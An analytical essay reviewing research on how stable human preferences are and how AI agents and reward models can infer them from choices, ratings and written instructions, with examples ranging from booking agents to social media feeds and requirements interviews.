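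Numbers that plausibly mean something do affect payments. Jung, Perfecto and Nelson (2016), in *Anchoring in payment*, ran 16 field studies with 21,997 people under "pay what you want" pricing, in which a suggested amount can look like a recommendation. People paid about 13% more on average when the numbers were higher, a much smaller effect than the first experiments suggested. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that results are inconsistent for valuations but robust for classic anchoring tasks.

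In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a newer and much larger synthesis, Schley and Weingarten collected 2,601 effects and found an average of 0.825 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for the Amsterdam wine. The average remained large after they allowed for publication bias. But their collection covers numerical judgements of many kinds, and the results vary enormously. The effects were smaller or absent when the anchoring number was random or when people had incentives. Those conditions matter most for the original claim about preferences, so the large average does not by itself revive it.

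The strong version of coherent arbitrariness, in which any passing number can set what people are willing to pay, therefore looks doubtful. But a booking agent's questions could still influence the answers it gets. When the agent asks, "Would you pay $100 to avoid an hour's layover?", the traveller has good reason to think that $100 is a normal figure. This may change their beliefs about what other people pay without changing how much they mind waiting, but the agent would record the same answer in both cases.

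The weak replications don't undermine the logical point that consistent answers can develop from an arbitrary start, so consistency alone doesn't show that a preference existed beforehand. Sometimes even whether people like or dislike something may be unsettled. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. A mistaken belief about the usual price is unlikely to explain that.

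### What a score of 10, 50 and 100 means

People who rate AI outputs face questions less familiar than what a bottle of wine is worth. Some researchers noticed early that raters' answers depend on how they are asked. Bansal, Dang and Grover, for instance, found that people can favor one AI answer when they rate each separately and another when they rank the two, much as people can choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

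*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises the further possibility that some ratings don't express a preference at all. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a *non-attitude*. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave barely related answers to the same political question when asked months apart. They may have answered to be cooperative, or to avoid looking ignorant. A paid rater has an even simpler reason to answer, since the task requires a score.

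Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful various requests were, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers counted two items as near-duplicates if a program scored their similarity in meaning above 0.9 in PRISM or above 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 was the maximum. They called a pair inconsistent if the same rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

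The 673 observations behind the second figure come from only seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs one request was more harmful than the other, so a difference in scores could be correct. In the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another wording of it. Both rates are still high, but three pairs are very few for estimating how often wording matters.

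For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues looked more closely at 44 inconsistent cases in which the same person had scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt from the same model. They sorted them into four kinds:

| Kind of response | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
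| Measurement artefact | 4 | 9% | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | A reply agreeing with a claim about insurrection leaders scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of only the cases where ratings differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't mean that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. The classification also depends heavily on the reply's content. A case counted as a non-attitude if the reply gave no plausible basis for a preference, and as a constructed preference if people could reasonably judge the reply in more than one way. The finding that every inconsistency about generic content was a non-attitude is therefore nearly true by definition. Nobody asked the raters what they had been thinking. The person who gave the greeting three different scores may have had no opinion, but may also have been comparing it with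 whatever they had just read.

### When removing raters changes the verdict

Inconsistency matters more when it doesn't average out, and in PluriHarms it apparently doesn't. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests.

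This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. Part of the pattern could come from the scale. Someone who gives nearly everything 95 or 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can shift their scores in either direction. Strict raters would look more reliable than lenient ones even if both held equally firm opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

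Critics can also argue that engineers already have tools for dealing with unreliable answers. A developer could extend the Bradley–Terry model with a separate error rate for each rater, or an adjustment for each item, and use the data to estimate which raters are reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but reply that different kinds of response need different treatment. A developer should discard a meaningless score for a greeting, but the two scores for the answer about Kanye West may both be informative once the developer knows whether the rater was rewarding balance or punishing evasion. They add that standard noise models are bad at handling errors that consistently lean in one direction.

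How raters without opinions choose can change which answer a reward model ranks first. Suppose 60% of raters have a view about two answers, and 80% of those prefer A. If the other 40% pick at random, A wins 68% of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5). The reward model then learns a gap of about 0.75, compared with about 1.39 among raters with opinions, but it still ranks A first. If the raters without opinions always pick the longer answer, and that is B, A wins only 48% of the comparisons and the reward model ranks B first.

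A noise model deals well enough with the random pickers, but the comparison alone can't distinguish a liking for B from a habit of picking long answers. To separate the two, a developer would have to vary length independently of content. The reply to the noise-model objection therefore seems right about systematic habits. It is weaker about directional bias in general, because a model that allows each rater to be strict or lenient could account for much of the 13-point difference.

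Inattention probably accounts for some of the inconsistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that it persisted among raters who passed attention checks. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits also explained almost none of the differences between raters, so a developer can't easily screen out inconsistent people before hiring them.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how steady people's answers are when the question is more serious than scoring a greeting. They asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including number of dependants, expected years of life gained, past drinking and time on the waiting list. A session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and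 the order of the features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, over periods of up to two weeks.

On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features conflicted. A random utility model predicts this pattern. The pattern also fits the construction view, since conflicting features give people more ways to reach an answer.

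Keswani and colleagues then examined whether people had changed how they decided. They fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. About 36% of the people were relatively stable in both their answers and their models, and over time they relied more on the features they considered most important. Another 38% were unstable in both, and the weights they gave the features appeared to shift from session to session.

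Some of that shifting could be estimation error. Each model estimates eight weights from only 60 choices, so a person who answers erratically will seem to have a different model each time, even if their values never change. The measure of how far the weights moved is also a running total, so it can only grow. Better evidence of real change is that sessions further apart agreed less, which random error alone wouldn't produce. But that relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12), so most of the differences between sessions must have had other causes.

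Unstable preferences are a problem for an AI system whatever causes them. When models were trained on each person's own choices, their error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable people, errors also tended to increase with the time since training. But the choices alone don't show why someone changed. A person who uses fewer features in the fourth session may have worked out what matters, or may be tired of the task. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a system would need people's reasons as well as their choices to distinguish between these explanations. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions over days, so the study can't show how a transplant doctor's views develop over years.

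### Where an agent can expect stable answers

Most of this evidence fits Fischhoff's suggestion that people's values are more settled on familiar matters. Arbitrary numbers appear to have more influence on how people value unfamiliar goods, at least when the numbers seem informative. But other people's opinions can also affect how people value familiar goods. After the Amsterdam participants traded in a market, their valuations of the wine moved closer to their group's average. They hadn't been told the shop price, so some of this shift may have been sensible learning about what the wine cost.

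Preferences are also more stable when the options clearly differ in quality. Most raters would probably give the same judgment each time on whether an answer to a sum is correct, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ordinary comparisons of AI answers measure real preferences. They are mainly concerned about comparisons involving harm, political neutrality and emotional support, where developers most want human guidance and raters are least likely to have a settled view. The traveller's refusal to spend 30 hours in an airport to save $5 is likely to be stable, but the exact point at which they would switch from flight A to flight B is much less so.

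### An experiment that could separate the two views

An experimenter could adapt Tufano's design to test *w* itself by recruiting 400 people, dividing them at random into groups, and paying them to wait in a dull room. Half of the groups would begin with a low going rate for an hour's wait and half with a high one. Suppose the average valuation starts at $25 in the low-rate groups and $65 in the high-rate groups.

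Everyone would then go through several short and long waits. The experimenter would have to assign them, because players in Delaney and colleagues' study often avoided options they wrongly expected to dislike. A few weeks later, each person would again privately value an hour of waiting, once by naming a price and once by making choices.

If people discover their preferences, the two averages should move closer together, and the prices should begin to agree with the choices. Averages of $43 and $47 would mean that experience had removed nine-tenths of the original difference. If the averages were $30 and $60, three-quarters of it would remain even though everyone now knew what waiting was like, and it would be hard to call either figure the discovered preference.

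The experiment would also need groups that saw the same going rates but did no waiting. If the difference between these groups shrank just as much, people would only have forgotten the number they started with.

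## Do choices tell a system more than words?

Suppose a traveller tells the booking agent that avoiding an hour of waiting is worth $54 to them, but last year's bookings fit a *w* of about $40. Flight B is the better buy at $54, but flight A is better at $40. Many economists would go with the bookings, because the traveller actually paid for those and only stated the $54.

### What people say they would pay

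Much of the evidence against relying on words comes from *contingent valuation*, the use of surveys to ask people what they would pay for things no market sells, such as the protection of a wilderness they will never visit. Billions of dollars came to depend on the method after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) recounts how a team that included Carson estimated for the state that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Another estimate, which counted only lost days of recreation, came to $4 million. Exxon settled for about $3 billion, then held a conference on research it had sponsored, which concluded that the method was unreliable.

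One complaint about stated preferences is *hypothetical bias*, the tendency to name a larger sum when you don't have to pay it. In *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) collected 28 studies that had elicited hypothetical and actual payments in the same way. Across 83 comparisons, the median hypothetical payment was 1.35 times the actual one, well below the commonly assumed factor of two or three, though some overstatements were much larger. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later analysis of 87 studies, put the overstatement at a factor of two.

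If the traveller's $54 is too high by a factor of 1.35, the true figure is $40 and the conflict with the bookings disappears. But the agent can't just divide everyone's answers by 1.35, because that number is a median across studies and this traveller's answer may have been accurate.

The other complaint is insensitivity to scope, meaning that people offer about the same amount however much of the good they would get. In 1993, the economist Peter Diamond and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to protect one of three wilderness areas in the western United States. The areas covered 1.3 million, 1 million and 0.7 million acres, but the groups' offers did not differ significantly. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, considers such problems the hardest to fix and thinks respondents are often essentially "inventing their answers on the fly".

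The wilderness result could have a reasonable explanation, since people may value a wilderness as a place rather than by the acre. Oil spills of different sizes make a cleaner test. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) analysed what people would pay to prevent spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and its baseline result was ambiguous.

Carson replies that nobody buys protection for a wilderness they never visit, so there are no purchases to study, and leaving the wilderness out of a cost-benefit analysis gives it a value of zero. Carson also argues that a good survey isn't really hypothetical. If people believe that the government may act on the results and could make them pay, a take-it-or-leave-it question gives them the same reason to answer honestly as a binding referendum. Some of the anomalies also appear in real trades. The gap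 between buying and selling prices, for instance, is about as large in markets as in surveys.

An expert panel chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow cautiously supported contingent valuation in 1993 as a starting point for assessing damages in court. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (Haab, Interis and colleagues, 2013) responded to Hausman's critique of the method but claimed only that the debate was still open.

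Carson's point about consequences is encouraging for booking agents, because they can ask questions whose answers they will act on. "Shall I spend $500 more on flight B?" is consequential because the agent will buy the ticket if the traveller says yes. "What is an hour of your time worth?" is much closer to a survey question.

### Thirteen lotteries and a written prompt

Ellis and Huang directly compared choices with written instructions. They had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries on their behalf. People could look back at their choices as they wrote, and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. They then made 13 new choices between similar pairs.

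For each person, Ellis and Huang ran two agents, both copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One saw the person's first 13 choices, and the other saw only the written prompt. Each agent's score was the share of the person's new choices that it predicted correctly. People had a reason to take every stage seriously, because their bonus could depend on a lottery that they or either agent had picked. They didn't know that the agents would be scored on their new choices, so they had no reason to make themselves predictable.

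| What the agent knew about the person | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between 74% and 71% is statistically reliable, but it amounts to less than half a choice in 13. An agent that knows nothing about someone can still reach the 65% baseline, for example by guessing that they will take an obviously better lottery. The choices added nine percentage points to that baseline and the prompts added six, so the prompts conveyed about two-thirds as much useful information.

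Two choices were enough to match the prompt when they came from the hard pairs or from a set designed to provoke violations of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Choices between easy pairs, in which one lottery was plainly better or worth much more on average, didn't reveal enough. The same should hold for flights. If the traveller turns down a $5,000 ticket that saves an hour, the agent learns almost nothing about *w*, whereas a choice between A and B at least shows whether *w* is above or below $42.

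### Why the prompts fell short

Claude's prompts did about as well as the choices, so text can hold nearly all of the useful information in 13 choices. People hadn't included that information in their own prompts, which averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" much more often, while Claude used "expected" and "value" more.

Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. That seems right, since people could see their own choices and so had the same material as Claude. But some people may also fail to notice the pattern in their choices, which better writing wouldn't fix, and the experiment doesn't separate these two problems. Language models don't always describe preferences well either. Prompts that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote from the choices led to only 71% accuracy, but GPT-5.4 reached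 74% when it used Claude's prompts.

The difficulty was greatest for people with complicated preferences. Among those whose first choices never showed the violations that Ellis and Huang tested for, prompts and choices did about equally well. Each additional violation lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for prompts but only 2.6 for choices. Someone who follows expected utility theory can describe much of what they want by saying how cautious they are, but someone who also gives special weight to certainty has to explain that too, and may not know that they do it.

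Choices worked better for 46% of people and prompts for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When one agent was better and people had to pick which would act for them, 56% picked the better one, which isn't reliably different from chance. A booking service that offers to learn from either a customer's history or their instructions therefore shouldn't expect customers to know which will work better for them.

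### How far the lottery result extends

The scoring favors choices over words. Ellis and Huang tested each agent against what the person chose next, so a recurring mistake counted as a preference, and an agent earned credit for repeating it. Suppose someone writes "always take the higher average payout" but then, out of fear, rejects a risky lottery that has the higher average. They might prefer an agent that followed the rule, but that agent's answer would count as wrong. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that evaluation is harder when impatience or a wish to look good makes people's words and choices differ.

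Choices between lotteries are also unusually easy to learn from, because every relevant feature is a number on the screen and the new pairs were close variants of the old ones. By contrast, a traveller's last five bookings might include two that an employer paid for and one for a trip with a toddler, and the fares would not show this.

Words compare better with choices when a system has few past choices to learn from. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) reports that language models given only people's descriptions of their tastes could compete with standard recommenders that had only a few liked items to learn from. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found in simulations with artificial agents that demonstrations taught better on easy tasks, but language gained the advantage as tasks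 became harder.

*Show or Tell?* (2020) describes a trade-off between the robustness of demonstrations and the precision of language. A demonstration usually teaches something, but the learner has to work out the reason for it. A speaker can state the reason exactly, but has to think to include it. Many teachers in that experiment immediately told the learner which objects were most valuable, but mentioned the worthless ones late or not at all. The traveller who asks for the cheapest flight without mentioning layovers similarly leaves out what to avoid.

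### Raters who reward length

In conversations with chatbots, what people say they value and how they rate answers seem almost unrelated at first. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset who had said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity, then rated 29,347 answers. Among answers to the same prompt, length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings, though it was not one of the qualities in the survey. An answer one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

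For each of seven qualities, Chen and colleagues picked a measurable feature of the text to stand for it, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority didn't reliably give its feature more weight. But they did give higher ratings to models that *other* participants had found strong on that quality. This suggests that people's stated priorities did reflect what they wanted, but that they were describing impressions that a count of numbers and names misses.

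People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Their general priorities didn't predict this. An agent should therefore learn more from a specific request like "no layovers over four hours" than from a general priority like "comfort matters to me", even though the second sounds more like a statement of values.

Chen and colleagues learned little about individuals from either choices or words. With a typical history of six conversations, personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what everyone tends to like improved them by 1.11 points.

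High ratings for longer answers are also hard to interpret. People may want detail, or they may want accuracy and mistake length for a sign of it, since they perceived longer answers as more factual. Their ratings would look the same in either case. A developer who responds by making answers longer would give people what they want only if they want detail, and would otherwise mislead them about accuracy.

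### Three travellers who buy the same ticket

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. Here are three explanations for a traveller who always buys flight A:

| What the traveller wants | How they choose | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest total cost, with waiting at $20 an hour | Compare the totals correctly | A |
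| The lowest total cost, with waiting at $60 an hour | Look at the fare and forget the layover | A |
| The *highest* total cost, with waiting at $20 an hour | Always pick the option that serves this goal worst | A |

An agent should keep buying A under the first explanation but buy B under the second. More bookings won't show which explanation is right if the traveller forgets the layover every time.

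Armstrong and Mindermann write behaviour as

π = p(R)

where R is a reward function describing what the person wants, p is a "planner" that turns wants into actions, and π is the resulting behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any R, some planner connects the two, because p could be a rule that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no goal at all, even for an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation.

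The obvious remedy is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner together, and find that it doesn't help. Let −p be the planner that does with any goal what p would do with the opposite goal. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. It also adds almost nothing to the program, which makes the third traveller about as simple as the first. Another very simple explanation is that people want exactly what they do and never make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that any explanation a human would find reasonable is more complicated than that, because it has to specify when each bias operates and how strongly.

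They say an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, so nobody would take the third traveller seriously. The second traveller is the practical worry, because real people forget layovers.

The theorem also applies to words, because speaking is behaviour. Someone could invent a planner that makes people say the opposite of what they want. But if the agent assumes that people usually mean what they say, "I hate long layovers, I just never notice them when I book" is enough to favour the second explanation. If it had assumed instead that people usually choose well, it would have settled on the first explanation and stayed with it.

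### When people use something more and like it less

Online platforms have assumed on a huge scale that what people click on and watch is what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

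In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. Each item in a feed is worth *v* on average to the forward-looking self, which could otherwise spend the time on something worth *W*. After each item, there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Once it has had enough, it would like to leave, but with probability *p* each item tempts the impulsive self to continue. For users who visit at all, the averages are

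session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the items they couldn't resist. Suppose *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1. A wanted item is then worth 0.5 more than the time it takes, and an unwanted one wastes time worth 1.

| Feed | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
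|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More interesting | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| More compulsive | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| As compulsive as users will tolerate | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the second feed from the third, although one makes users better off than before and the other makes them worse off. If it keeps making the feed more compulsive, sessions lengthen until the user gets nothing out of visiting. If it goes any further, the user quits, which the platform wouldn't expect if it had taken longer sessions as a sign of happier users. In this model, the platform wants its users to be happy but misreads their behaviour.

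Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the forward-looking self's preferences are the person's real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and people can reasonably reject it, since an evening of silly videos may be exactly what someone wanted. The model does allow for content that is both more compulsive and more enjoyable. With such content, engagement and value rise together for a while before they diverge.

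### A feed ranked by what people said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested for this gap on Twitter. For each of 806 users in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the site's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

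Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Users wanted the engagement feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's (by 0.18), but they liked its tweets as a whole slightly more (by 0.06). Engagement was therefore a misleading guide to which political tweets people wanted, and a weak but usable guide overall. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement feed increased the time people spent on the site, so judging the feed by time spent would greatly exaggerate how much better it was, if it was better at all.

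Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. Most of that improvement came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the hostility fell greatly, and users did not see more tweets from their own side.

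The third feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, so a full-scale version might look quite different. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people's stated preferences reflect wiser judgment, since many apparently still wanted to read attacks on their opponents when given a moment to reflect.

### "Unless otherwise asked"

A choice shows what someone did in one situation, while a sentence can cover situations that haven't happened yet. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read 1,500 short answers in which PRISM participants described how an AI should behave. Many answers contained conditions. One person wanted an AI that "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Others distinguished what the AI should do by default from what it should do on request, wanted different behaviour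 around children, or listed things it must never do.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that the paired comparisons used in RLHF lose these distinctions. A single comparison certainly does, because someone who picks the less human-sounding of two answers might object to human-sounding answers always, by default, or only on this topic. A reward model could learn some of the conditions from many comparisons, since it scores each answer together with the prompt, which may contain the request. But the data must include enough prompts with the request and enough without it. The data may never include a case that tests a rule about something rare or dangerous, and a rater who chooses between two dangerous recipes can't show a developer that the system should never provide either.

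Survey respondents were explicitly invited to say how an AI should adapt to different contexts, so their answers can't show how often people would add conditions unprompted. The answers do show that ordinary people can state such conditions in a sentence or two.

People who use the same word can also disagree about what it means. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant the consensus of experts, some wanted every side presented, and others wanted facts that experts might consider fringe. An agent told to "be truthful" would need a follow-up question or a few examples. Choices aren't always a good substitute. In a sample of 50 conversations, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found two in which the user had picked the answer with the most factual errors. Two cases are far too few to show how common this is, but users can easily make this mistake when the errors are plausible.

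### When instructions and history conflict

Ellis and Huang also gave some agents both the person's choices and their prompt. In roughly a quarter of cases, the two led to different predictions. Claude then followed the prompt 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods may explain the difference, though they didn't test this. For the traveller who says $54 but books as if *w* were $40, the choice of model could decide which flight they get.

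A system would do better to weigh choices and words by how they came about. Past choices deserve more weight when the person saw the alternatives, bore the consequences, has faced similar decisions several times and wouldn't regret the result. They are especially useful for trade-offs that people find hard to quantify, such as how much risk to accept or how much money an hour is worth. Words deserve more weight when the history is short or comes from different circumstances, when the choices were impulsive, or when the person is stating an exception or a limit. A statement also deserves more weight if it is specific or has consequences.

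If the traveller paid for last year's flights and compared the layovers each time, the agent has good reason to trust the $40 figure. If their employer refused to pay more than $1,000 a ticket, the traveller could not have bought flight B, so the bookings give the agent no reason to doubt the $54 figure.

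## Does questioning by human analysts improve requirements or distort them?

An analyst who interviews the traveller to design a new booking agent will record many more requirements than "the cheapest flight". Some will be things the traveller already wanted but hadn't mentioned, and others will be wishes the traveller formed during the interview. A few may have occurred only to the analyst. Someone reading the finished list won't be able to tell which requirements came from which source.

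### How much of the list comes from the client

To separate these, an experimenter has to know what the client wanted before the interview. Ferrari, Spoletini and Debnath (2022), in *How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation?*, used a fictional client. One of the researchers played the administrator of a summer camp and studied about 50 short statements of what the camp's software should do, such as keeping track of each camper. Graduate students in software engineering played the analysts. Each interviewed the client for 15 minutes, worked on the answers for two weeks, interviewed him for another 15 minutes and then wrote 50 to 60 statements of their own. The client answered from his list when he could and improvised otherwise.

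The researchers analysed the work of 30 students. On average, only about a third of a student's statements matched the client's original ideas (the 95% confidence interval was 30% to 38%). More than half added something new to a topic on his list. Another 12% to 20% introduced new topics, most often security and privacy. The emphasis changed too:

| Topic | Share of the client's list | Average share of the analysts' lists |
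|---|---|---|
| Registering and managing customers | 64% | 26% |
| Communication | 15% | 32% |
| Managing staff | 9% | 16% |
| Running individual camps | 8% | 10% |
| Facilities | 6% | 8% |

The lists also differed greatly from one another. Managing customers took up 6% of one analyst's list and 55% of another's, although both had interviewed the same client. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that analysts and clients create requirements together.

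That seems right, but the figures probably overstate the analysts' role. The students had to write at least 50 statements after half an hour of conversation, so some presumably made up items to reach the quota. The experiment also ended before anyone asked the client which additions he would accept. A client who hadn't thought about the privacy of children's records would probably welcome the suggestion, but might not want a feature that lets campers tag one another in posts.

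### Which questions bring out more

*Effectiveness of requirements elicitation techniques* (2006), a systematic review, found that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. The analyst's experience made no apparent difference, and the studies found no significant benefit from using intermediate representations during elicitation.

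The evidence behind these conclusions is thin. Dieste, Lopez and Ramos report in *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques* that the original review covered 30 studies of 43 techniques. Few studies repeated an earlier experiment exactly, and many left out the statistics needed to pool their results. The reviewers therefore counted how often studies of similar techniques agreed, so they had to decide which techniques were similar. For example, in laddering, the analyst arranges a user's answers in a hierarchy. The reviewers treated this as the same technique as a version from marketing research that allows only two branches at each level.

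When Dieste and colleagues included 13 more studies, they added five findings and revised four, including one they had to withdraw. Interviews still performed best in most situations, although laddering or card sorting was sometimes more efficient.

The interviewer's choice of questions matters a good deal. Rogich and Browne (1998), in *Directed Questions for Structured Interviews in Requirements Determination*, asked 45 adults who used computers at work what an online grocery shop should do. They assigned 15 people at random to each of three sets of questions. The first set asked who, what, when, where, how and why. The second came from a theory of how people organise knowledge. The third asked about goals, processes, tasks and data, and added prompts to counter overconfidence and help people remember.

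| Questions about | Requirements per person | General topics | Detailed categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who, what, when, where, how, why | 30.8 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| Knowledge structures | 40.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| The task | 66.3 | 9.1 | 19.3 |

The task questions more than doubled the number of requirements. But the small difference in general topics was not statistically significant, so people mostly gave more detail about the same things. Mitzi Pitts and Browne reported in 2007 that prompts of this kind, which might ask someone to work through a scenario or argue against what they have just said, also helped practising analysts gather more requirements.

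Rogich and Browne chose online grocery shopping because it was rare at the time and their participants were unlikely to have thought about it. Many of the 66 requirements must therefore have taken shape during the interview, so these results don't show that good questions uncover more of what people already want. The requirements may still have been good, but counting them can't show whether anyone would have missed them if they had been left out.

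Asking more follow-up questions also seems to produce more depth but less breadth. Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026), in *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, compared 21 untrained interviewers who had AI help with their questions with 22 trained interviewers who had none. The AI-assisted group asked more follow-up questions per topic (3.4 against 1.2) but covered fewer topics (about 10 against 15). Their interviews produced slightly more detailed requirements but fewer goals per turn of conversation (0.98 against 1.27). The groups also differed in training and recruitment, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference.

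### What people leave out unless asked

People often reason from assumptions that seem too obvious to mention. *Context-Driven Elicitation of Default Requirements* (Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner, 2012) gives the example of an employee who chooses freight companies and wants them to be punctual. When the employee doesn't know a company's record, they assume that a company with its own vehicles is usually on time. An analyst who writes down only "must be punctual" will build software that chooses differently from the employee.

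Such an assumption holds by default until something contradicts it. Burnay and colleagues tested what makes people abandon such assumptions by giving 260 students a story about transport. In the story, a newspaper reported that types of transport with their own infrastructure, such as trains and boats, were usually reliable. A year later, trains were running late. The students had to say whether they would still trust boats.

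Their answers depended on details that an analyst could easily leave out. When the two types of transport in the story competed strongly, 50% still trusted boats, but only 13% did when the two collaborated strongly. When the story was set in present-day Belgium, 44% trusted boats. When it was set in 2025, then 13 years away, 7% did and nearly half said they couldn't tell.

These results are a reason to ask when and where an assumption holds. They are less useful for estimating how much the question would add to an interview, because the students only filled in questionnaires. Each student also answered four versions in a row, which may have suggested to them that their answers should change.

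In *What Stakeholders Will or Won't Say* (2014), Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner used the idea to build a map of topics for analysts to consult before an interview. They interviewed requirements engineers to identify the topics, then surveyed business people about which ones they would raise without being asked. An analyst can prepare questions about the rest. But the map relies largely on people's predictions of what they would raise, and they may not predict which topics they will forget.

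Analysts also fail to follow up on what clients say. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) lists common mistakes, including accepting unclear or contradictory answers and asking about several requirements at once.

### What a misunderstanding can reveal

Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, argue that a confusing answer can help an analyst. They collected 232 remarks that one analyst found ambiguous in 34 interviews, in which he asked software engineers and experts in fields such as medicine and art history about software they would like to have. One art historian wanted software to help attribute paintings, and the analyst asked whether the pictures were stored as JPEG or TIFF files. The historian replied that there was no digital archive, which he had known all along but hadn't thought relevant.

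Ferrari and colleagues judged that only 9% of the ambiguities in interviews with software engineers, and 4% of those with other experts, revealed nothing new. They warn against treating these figures as proof, and their examples are more persuasive than the percentages. One of the researchers was the analyst, the team classified the conversations itself, and the study had no comparison group.

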